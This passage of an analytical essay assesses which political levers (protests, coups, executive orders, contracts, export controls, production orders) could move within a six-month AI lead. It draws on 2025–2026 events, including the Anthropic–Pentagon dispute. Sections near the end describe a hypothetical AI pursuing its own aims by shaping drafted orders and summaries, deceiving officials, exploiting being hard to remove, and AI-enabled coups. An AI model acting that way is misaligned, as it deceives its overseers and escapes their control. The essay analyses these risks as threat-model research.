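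Nepal has about 30 million people, but the vote on the server was small enough that an AI with a few thousand accounts could have swung it. Anybody with a link could join from any country. Nobody has shown that an AI tried, and it would still have needed the president and the army chief to accept the result.

### The movements that failed

Estimating how often governments fall quickly requires counting those that survived as well as those that fell. Chenoweth and Cebul discuss recent youth protests in ten countries. By the end of 2025, the top leaders of Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Peru had left office. Those of Indonesia, Kenya, Morocco, the Philippines, Serbia and Tanzania were still in office, though not all the protesters had wanted to remove them. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people.

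Iran was the largest test of mass protest in early 2026. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country within two weeks. In January security forces killed thousands of people, and the protests died down with the government still in power. The government might have fallen if the soldiers had refused to shoot.

The best statistics cover maximalist campaigns, which try to remove a national leader or win independence. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts a campaign as successful if it achieves this within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010, and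 that of violent ones fell to 8 per cent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, estimates that movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 per cent of the time since 2010. That estimate covers a different group of movements, so it doesn't contradict the 34 per cent figure.

Successful campaigns often take more than a year. *Speeding Up Success*, a study led by Ilker Kalin, covers 381 campaigns from 1945 to 2013. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) gives the study's main results.

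| Time since the campaign began | Nonviolent campaigns that had succeeded | Violent campaigns that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 9% |
| 3 years | 51% | 13% |

If the chance of success were the same every month of the first year, about 16 per cent of nonviolent campaigns would succeed within six months (1 − √0.7). The true figure may have been a little higher, because success seems to come disproportionately early. At the first year's rate, 66 per cent would have succeeded within three years, but only 51 per cent did. But nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010 than in most of the period Kalin studied. About one in six is probably a generous estimate of the chance that a movement starting today would succeed within six months, and most discontented countries have no such movement.

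Larger protest campaigns are much more likely to succeed. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth said that campaigns with the active support of 3.5 per cent of the population had always succeeded. In the United States that would be about 11.5 million people. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, which the government crushed with the help of Saudi troops. Few campaigns reach that size. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010.

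Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements than to cleverer repression. Movements now rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, even though strikes hurt a government more. Chenoweth and Cebul add that movements organised online gather quickly but often have no leader who can keep followers peaceful or make a deal that the others will honour. AI could help a movement find supporters and write slogans, but many movements can already draw a crowd in a few days. It seems harder for outsiders to supply discipline or a trusted negotiator.

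### Coups

A coup needs far fewer people than a mass protest. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games among officers. Most officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side and avoiding a battle within the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters and the government each try to convince officers that their own side is certain to win. Once most officers expect the same result, it usually follows within hours or days.

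In Niger, the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The army command backed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. In Turkey, part of the army tried to seize power on the evening of 15 July 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television through a video call on a presenter's phone and urged people to go out into the streets. His appearance showed soldiers and civilians that the plotters had not captured him. By the next morning the coup was failing.

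Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which just under half (227) succeeded. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They include only open attempts, so plots that the police discover or the plotters abandon aren't counted as failures. The odds for someone still planning a coup are therefore much worse than even.

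An outsider would also have difficulty persuading officers to join a coup, because officers listen to commanders they know and a plotter who consults too many people risks arrest. Forethought's scenarios of AI-enabled coups avoid this problem because machines replace the soldiers. With human soldiers, the takeover itself is quick, but the plotters may first need months or years to work out whom they can trust.

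### Who benefits from an unstable government?

When a government is close to collapse, a little information can decide whether it falls, which favours a skilled persuader. Kuran thinks revolutionary leaders are unusually good at detecting and exposing a regime's weakness. An AI company might be able to do the same, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a pollster. It could discover that millions of people privately hate a government they praise in public.

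It still couldn't predict when they would act. In Granovetter's square, the forecast depends on whether one person out of 100 has a threshold of 1 or 2, and on who knows whom. When Granovetter's team gave members of the first crowd some friends who influenced them more than strangers did, the most common result for most of the settings they tried was one rioter instead of 100. The randomness in Macy and Evtushenko's model makes this sensitivity less extreme, but no company could measure a whole country's thresholds well enough to predict the month in which people would act.

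Starting a protest with invented supporters may not work for long either. In Lohmann's account, the Leipzig marches persuaded people because marching was dangerous. Online posts are much easier to fake than a crowd in a square. An AI can produce a million angry ones with almost no effort or risk, and once people realise this, they can learn very little from the posts about what their neighbours think.

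The government could also use AI to flood the same networks with praise for itself, so that each opponent feels alone, or to search private messages for likely instigators. In Granovetter's first crowd, arresting the one person with a threshold of 0 would prevent the riot.

Even a persuader who brought down a government would have little control over who replaced it. The dissidents who led East Germany's opposition in 1989 ran in the free election of March 1990 as Alliance 90 and won 2.9 per cent of the vote. In Egypt, the young protesters' uprising led to a military council, then an elected president from the Muslim Brotherhood, and then another military takeover in 2013. Students in Bangladesh helped choose Yunus as interim leader, but one of the two old ruling parties won the election of February 2026. Syria is the only one of these cases in which the people who started the final push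 held power a year later, and they had an army and years of practice at governing.

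## Which political levers could move within six months?

Officials already in office can often change a policy within days, because many of their powers need neither a new law nor an election. They can sign orders, appoint advisers, choose suppliers, restrict exports, direct factories and leave rules unenforced. Somebody with a short AI lead would probably try to influence how officials use these powers before trying to topple a government, which is a less direct way to change policy. The best recent examples come from the United States, where the leading AI companies are.

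### Executive orders

The US president can sign an executive order, a written instruction to the departments he runs, on any day. The White House's official list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has four AI orders between the end of September 2025 and the start of June 2026, about one every two months. An AI company might therefore have two or three chances to influence an order during a six-month lead.

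A well-connected person can block an executive order at the last minute. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) recounts how the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May. The draft order included a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, phoned the president that morning to object. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hbefore it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* says that calls made in one night overturned five weeks of debate inside the government.

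Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days after the objectors persuaded him to back off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that wanted it signed, and more than 60 Trump supporters had just asked for compulsory testing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also found wide support for regulation in Trump's movement. The objectors may have won a shorter window for government access. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the draft set it at 90 days, whereas the signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30.

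After an order is signed, agencies still have to carry it out. This one gave them 30 days for most of its cybersecurity tasks and 60 days to design the testing system, using money Congress had already approved. The Washington think tank CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers behave, because most of the big ones had already agreed to government tests (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Agencies probably move fastest when an order costs them nothing. For example, the September order renamed AI "super intelligence" in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and within seven weeks the Commerce Department was issuing a rule about "super intelligence" chips.

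A court can block an executive order that exceeds the president's powers, and a new president can revoke any predecessor's order on the first day in office. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, when the order was less than 15 months old.

### Appointments and contracts

The president can hire an adviser within a day. More than a thousand senior posts need the Senate's approval, which commonly takes months. An acting official can usually fill one of these posts for 210 days, which is longer than a six-month lead. The law mostly limits acting jobs to people already in government, so a company would have to find an ally there instead of sending its own staff. The president can dismiss advisers and acting officials as quickly as he appointed them.

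Contracts give a company a more lasting place in government, but a newcomer has to wait for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic became a military supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024. The company got top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, three times as long as a six-month lead. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

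A company that already has clearance and a contract may be able to add work to that contract within weeks. If the contract is new, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress, which has 100 days to rule. The department usually has to put the contract on hold until the ruling. The government can also generally cancel a contract at any time if it pays for the work done.

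### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

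Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department of War had relied on two different laws. The dates below come mainly from the California order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days | 7 |
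| 26 March | A California judge rules for Anthropic at an interim stage | 27 |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation | 40 |
| 27 August | The California judge finds the ban and the first designation unlawful | 181 |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second designation by 2 votes to 1 | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case | 228 |

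The government acted in three days, and neither court gave a final ruling within six months. The California judge took only 17 days to issue an interim ruling in Anthropic's favor. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's wartime needs than to one company's finances, so Anthropic stayed excluded under the other law.

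The judges disagreed about whether the government had acted on a legitimate concern. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Their only written justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Washington majority thought the department could reasonably worry that Anthropic might change Claude so that it refused military tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dissenting judge warned that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

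The formal ban also didn't end informal contact, so a company can apparently lose a government's business and still keep some access to its senior officials. Right after the ban, defence officials were still negotiating with Anthropic and told it they were "very close". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later met officials in the West Wing, Tech Policy Press reported.

### Chip exports and unenforced rules

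Export controls can also help a leader by slowing foreign rivals, which lengthens the lead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese AI companies had been using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

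The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November, four days before it took effect. Those four days don't include the time spent writing the rule. The public has until 19 January to comment, though the rule is already in force. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

The office that issues a rule may not decide what it says. BIS issues export rules, but it announced that this rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A company that had spent years getting to know the export officials might have had little say in it.

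Another rule can reverse an export control just as quickly. In January 2026 the same bureau made it easier to sell China some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Ten months later it tightened the rules on remote access. Courts are a smaller obstacle to export controls than they were to the Anthropic ban, because Congress has exempted these controls from most of the usual judicial review.

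Officials can also change policy by not enforcing a rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and companies largely ignored it for 18 months even though it formally remained in effect. The November 2026 rule removed most of it.

An agency can stop enforcing a rule the same day it decides to, and US courts rarely force agencies to prosecute. But a company that relies on non-enforcement takes a risk, because a later administration can often still seek penalties for what the company did while nobody was enforcing the law. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that an older licence requirement, from 2023, had applied throughout the pause (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). According to Morrison Foerster, the November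 rule also contains disputed claims about whether some earlier data-centre deals were legal.

### Orders to factories

The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, comes closest to combining political influence with physical buildout. The president can use it to make companies fill government orders first and to pay for new production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises it as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries.

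Trump used the Defense Production Act twice in 2026 for different purposes. On 11 June he invoked it for weapons and their supply chains (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*), after war with Iran had run down stocks of interceptor missiles (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). By October the government was also using the act to fund energy projects that Republicans supported, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). An AI company that needed electricity could plausibly ask for funding under the act too.

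An order under the act can get goods made within weeks in the right conditions. On 27 March 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. The first left its plant in Kokomo, Indiana, three weeks later, and the company had made 30,000 by the start of September. But GM had begun work before the order, the plant already made electronics, and a smaller firm, Ventec, supplied a finished design. A company that wanted general-purpose robots would need a working robot and a supply of reducers before an order could help it.

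Hegseth also threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, and that Hegseth called it a danger days later. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act can force a developer to change what its AI will do.

### The levers side by side

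The lower part of the table recalls the slower and riskier routes, with a new factory for comparison.

| Lever | Fastest time | Usual time | Whose consent | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an order by phone | Hours | Depends on access | The president | Very easily; he signed 12 days later |
| Executive order | 1 day to sign | 1–2 months for agencies to act | The president, then agencies | A successor can revoke it in a day |
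| Adviser or acting official | 1 day | Days or weeks; months with a Senate vote | The president, sometimes the Senate | He can dismiss them in a day |
| Government contract | Weeks for an existing supplier | Over a year for a newcomer | Contracting officials; Congress for money | Easily, at a price |
| Excluding a supplier | 3 days from ultimatum to ban | Up to 180 days to remove its products | The department's head | Months or years in court |
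| Export rule | 4 days from announcement to force | Months, with drafting | Commerce, Treasury, the White House | Another rule, within months |
| Production order | 3 weeks to first goods | Months; years for new plants | The president, suppliers | Easily, but new plants remain |
| Not enforcing a rule | Same day | Lasts until policy changes | The responsible agency | At any time |
| Persuading voters | 15 minutes each | Weeks for a campaign | People willing to talk | Most of the effect fades by itself |
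| Earning an official's trust | Minutes | A month to several years | The official | A few visible mistakes |
| Buying a media company | 2 months | 2–7 months | The seller, regulators | The audience can leave |
| Campaign money | 6 months to the first votes | 14 months to a general election | Voters | The next election |
| Winning an election | 46 days after an early call | 1–3 years of waiting | Voters | The next election, or a court |
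| New prime minister, no election | 5 days | 15 days after a resignation | The governing parties | The same way |
| Ordinary law | Under 2 months | 9–18 months | Every veto player | Hard, for the same reason |
| Emergency law | 1 day | 2–6 weeks, if any law passes | A frightened legislature | Often lasts for years |
| Mass protest | 1 day | Over a year, and most fail | Soldiers who won't shoot | Unpredictable |
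| Coup | Hours | Months of plotting; half of attempts fail | Enough officers | Another coup |
| New robot factory | 6–9 months, in China | 2 years or more in the West | Builders, suppliers, permit offices | The plant remains |

The political levers that move fastest tend to be the easiest to reverse, because they need only one person's agreement and someone else can change that person's mind a week later. The main exception is an emergency law, which can pass quickly and is harder to reverse, but a company can't safely create the emergency it would need.

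### Six months with friends in government

Suppose an American company has a six-month lead in AI, an existing defence contract and officials who answer its calls. It wants more government work, tighter export rules, and land and electricity for a robot factory. It has also arranged to convert a car plant, with work starting on the first day. This hypothetical example assumes that almost everything goes well.

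| Month | What the company gets | What rivals and opponents do | What factories can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The White House shelves an order it dislikes; officials receive its own draft | Rivals phone the same officials | Drones from plants that already make them |
| 2 | The president signs its order; an ally becomes a White House adviser | Journalists report the connection | More drones |
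| 3 | Agencies finish their 30-day tasks; a new rule cuts off foreign rivals' chips | Rivals sue and seek an interim ruling | Similar products from existing plants, if designs are ready |
| 4 | Agencies finish their 60-day tasks; the Pentagon enlarges the existing contract | Bidders protest against any new contract | No robots yet |
| 5 | Several departments use its AI for summaries and drafts | Rivals persuade the president to narrow the order | No robots yet |
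| 6 | It signs whatever agreements it can before the lead ends | A rival offers an equally good model | The first robots from the converted plant, at the very earliest |

A new factory in the West would deliver its first robots in about month 24, which is 18 months after the lead had ended. Even on the most optimistic construction schedule, every political entry in the table comes before the first robot is delivered.

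The political plan is harder than it looks because its steps depend on one another. Among other things, the president must sign, rivals must fail to talk him out of it, agencies must act on time, the courts must let the order stand, and the Pentagon must enlarge the contract. If each of these five steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). If a very committed president raised each chance to 90 per cent, the overall chance would be 59 per cent.

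Opponents can use every fast lever too. Sacks needed only one phone call, and anyone who wanted the order reinstated needed only one as well. Allies can also organise quickly. Four days after Anthropic sued, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, even though their employers stood to gain Anthropic's contracts. People at a trailing company may fear an aggressive government more than the leading company.

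If all goes well, after six months the company has a bigger contract, a friendly adviser and a rule that hampers Chinese competitors, which together could be worth billions of dollars. But it still can't tax or arrest anybody, and the president could quickly reverse most of these gains.

### Starting as a government or as an AI

A president with the same lead could sign the order on the first day, but he would have more trouble getting to use the AI if a private company owned it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he was right because the leading models were so close in capability. If Anthropic had been six months ahead, banning it would have meant giving up that lead, and the 180 days allowed for replacing Claude would have taken up nearly all of the six months. A developer's refusal is therefore a stronger check on a government when the developer is far ahead.

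A government could try to take the model by force or by law, but it would still need people to run and improve it. Engineers can resign, and a sudden seizure would probably reduce the lead it was meant to capture. According to Just Security, the June order also depends on the industry's cooperation, though it could give officials a lasting say over who gets new models.

An AI pursuing its own aims would have no legal standing, so it would need a human to act for it during most of the company's six months. Its best opportunities would come earlier in the process, when it drafts the order or decides which objections to put in the minister's summary. If officials already use it every day, it could start immediately. If they don't, it would have to wait for someone to install it, and a security review could take longer than the lead lasts.

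Being hard to replace might protect the AI for a while. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude because staff and contractors had built it into their work, so an AI that officials merely disliked might stay in use for months after an order to remove it. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms. If officials found that the AI itself was deceiving them, they would have a strong reason to disconnect it that day, and it couldn't ask a judge for help as Anthropic could. A rival's model that checked the AI's summaries could expose the deception in the first week, or might never detect it.

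### What politics and production need from each other

Political influence can greatly shorten construction for one favoured company without speeding it up for the country as a whole. Suppose a manufacturer delivers four gas turbines a month and has 144 orders ahead of the company's, so the company would wait 36 months. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could move it to the front, and its turbine might arrive next month. The factory would make no more turbines, so the 144 other customers would each wait slightly longer, and some would complain to their senators.

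Within six months, the favoured company could realistically get the land, the permits and a place in the queue, but it would still have to prepare the site and install the turbine. Officials can waive a permit or hand over public land in a day, but training electricians and pouring concrete take longer. The pipeline to New York also has to be built before it can carry gas.

Political influence also depends on physical power, because people or machines have to carry out orders. Trump's post of 27 February addressed every federal agency, yet Judge Lin found that some of the agencies Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action or only interim measures, though some may have had no Claude to remove. South Korea's soldiers were slow to clear the National Assembly in 2024, and in each of the sudden collapses from East Germany to Nepal, the army stopped protecting the leader. A company that controls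 a president's opinions still depends on thousands of officials, officers and technicians who can refuse, delay or leak.

Machines that obeyed only the company or the president would remove that dependence, but building them takes years. Somebody who won political influence in six months would have to keep it until factories had produced enough of these machines, without an AI lead and probably through at least one election.

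### Could elections stay but stop mattering?

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, thinks elections and laws could formally remain in place but lose most of their force. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she argues that anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup now needs many people to cooperate, and those people have leverage because they can withhold their work. If AI could do all valuable work, a small group could carry out plans that most people found abhorrent. People with money could also buy labour much faster, since copying an AI worker is quicker than raising and training a human.

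In Hadshar's example, Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people hear. Hadshar expects them to gain this power by making deals and turning the public against their opponents, and she doesn't think robot armies would be central.

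Officials can stop enforcing a law without advanced AI. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months while officials declined to enforce it. But the government could have resumed enforcement on any day, because the officials responsible still had their jobs. The outcome Hadshar describes is worse because the people who might restore a law would no longer have any way to do so.

Whether rulers need to build more infrastructure before AI can replace the people they rely on depends on who those people are. AI could replace analysts, lawyers and many civil servants using existing data centres, although Hadshar acknowledges that a shortage of computing power could slow this. A president could then use AI to write and process orders that human staff would have refused to handle. This could begin during a six-month lead, but governments have been slow to adopt AI, as the Pentagon was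 with chatbots.

Soldiers, police officers and power-station workers are harder to replace. The United States has about two million soldiers and police. If each robot replaced three of them by working around the clock, about 700,000 robots would be enough. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which would be sufficient if robots can do such work by then. Replacing all 160 million or so working Americans would take more than 50 million robots. If factories made 3 million in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total during the fifth year. Software could do the office jobs, which would bring the date forward.

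On these rough numbers, a ruler could stop needing loyal soldiers several years before he stopped needing workers. Citizens could still strike in those years, but the army's refusal to shoot, which decided many of the sudden revolutions, would no longer protect them. In Hadshar's version without robot armies, soldiers could still refuse. That version therefore seems less permanent than she suggests until somebody builds robot armies, unless the public is too content or misinformed to want a change.

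She takes that last possibility seriously, and it depends less on construction than the rest of her argument. Voters who like their handouts may never test whether the army would side with them. She also sees reasons for hope. Nearly everyone outside the small group would lose power, and AI tools might help that majority organise faster than ever before. Among other measures, she favours making sure that several branches of government have the best AI, so that a court or a legislature doesn't have to rely on the president's system to find out what he is doing.
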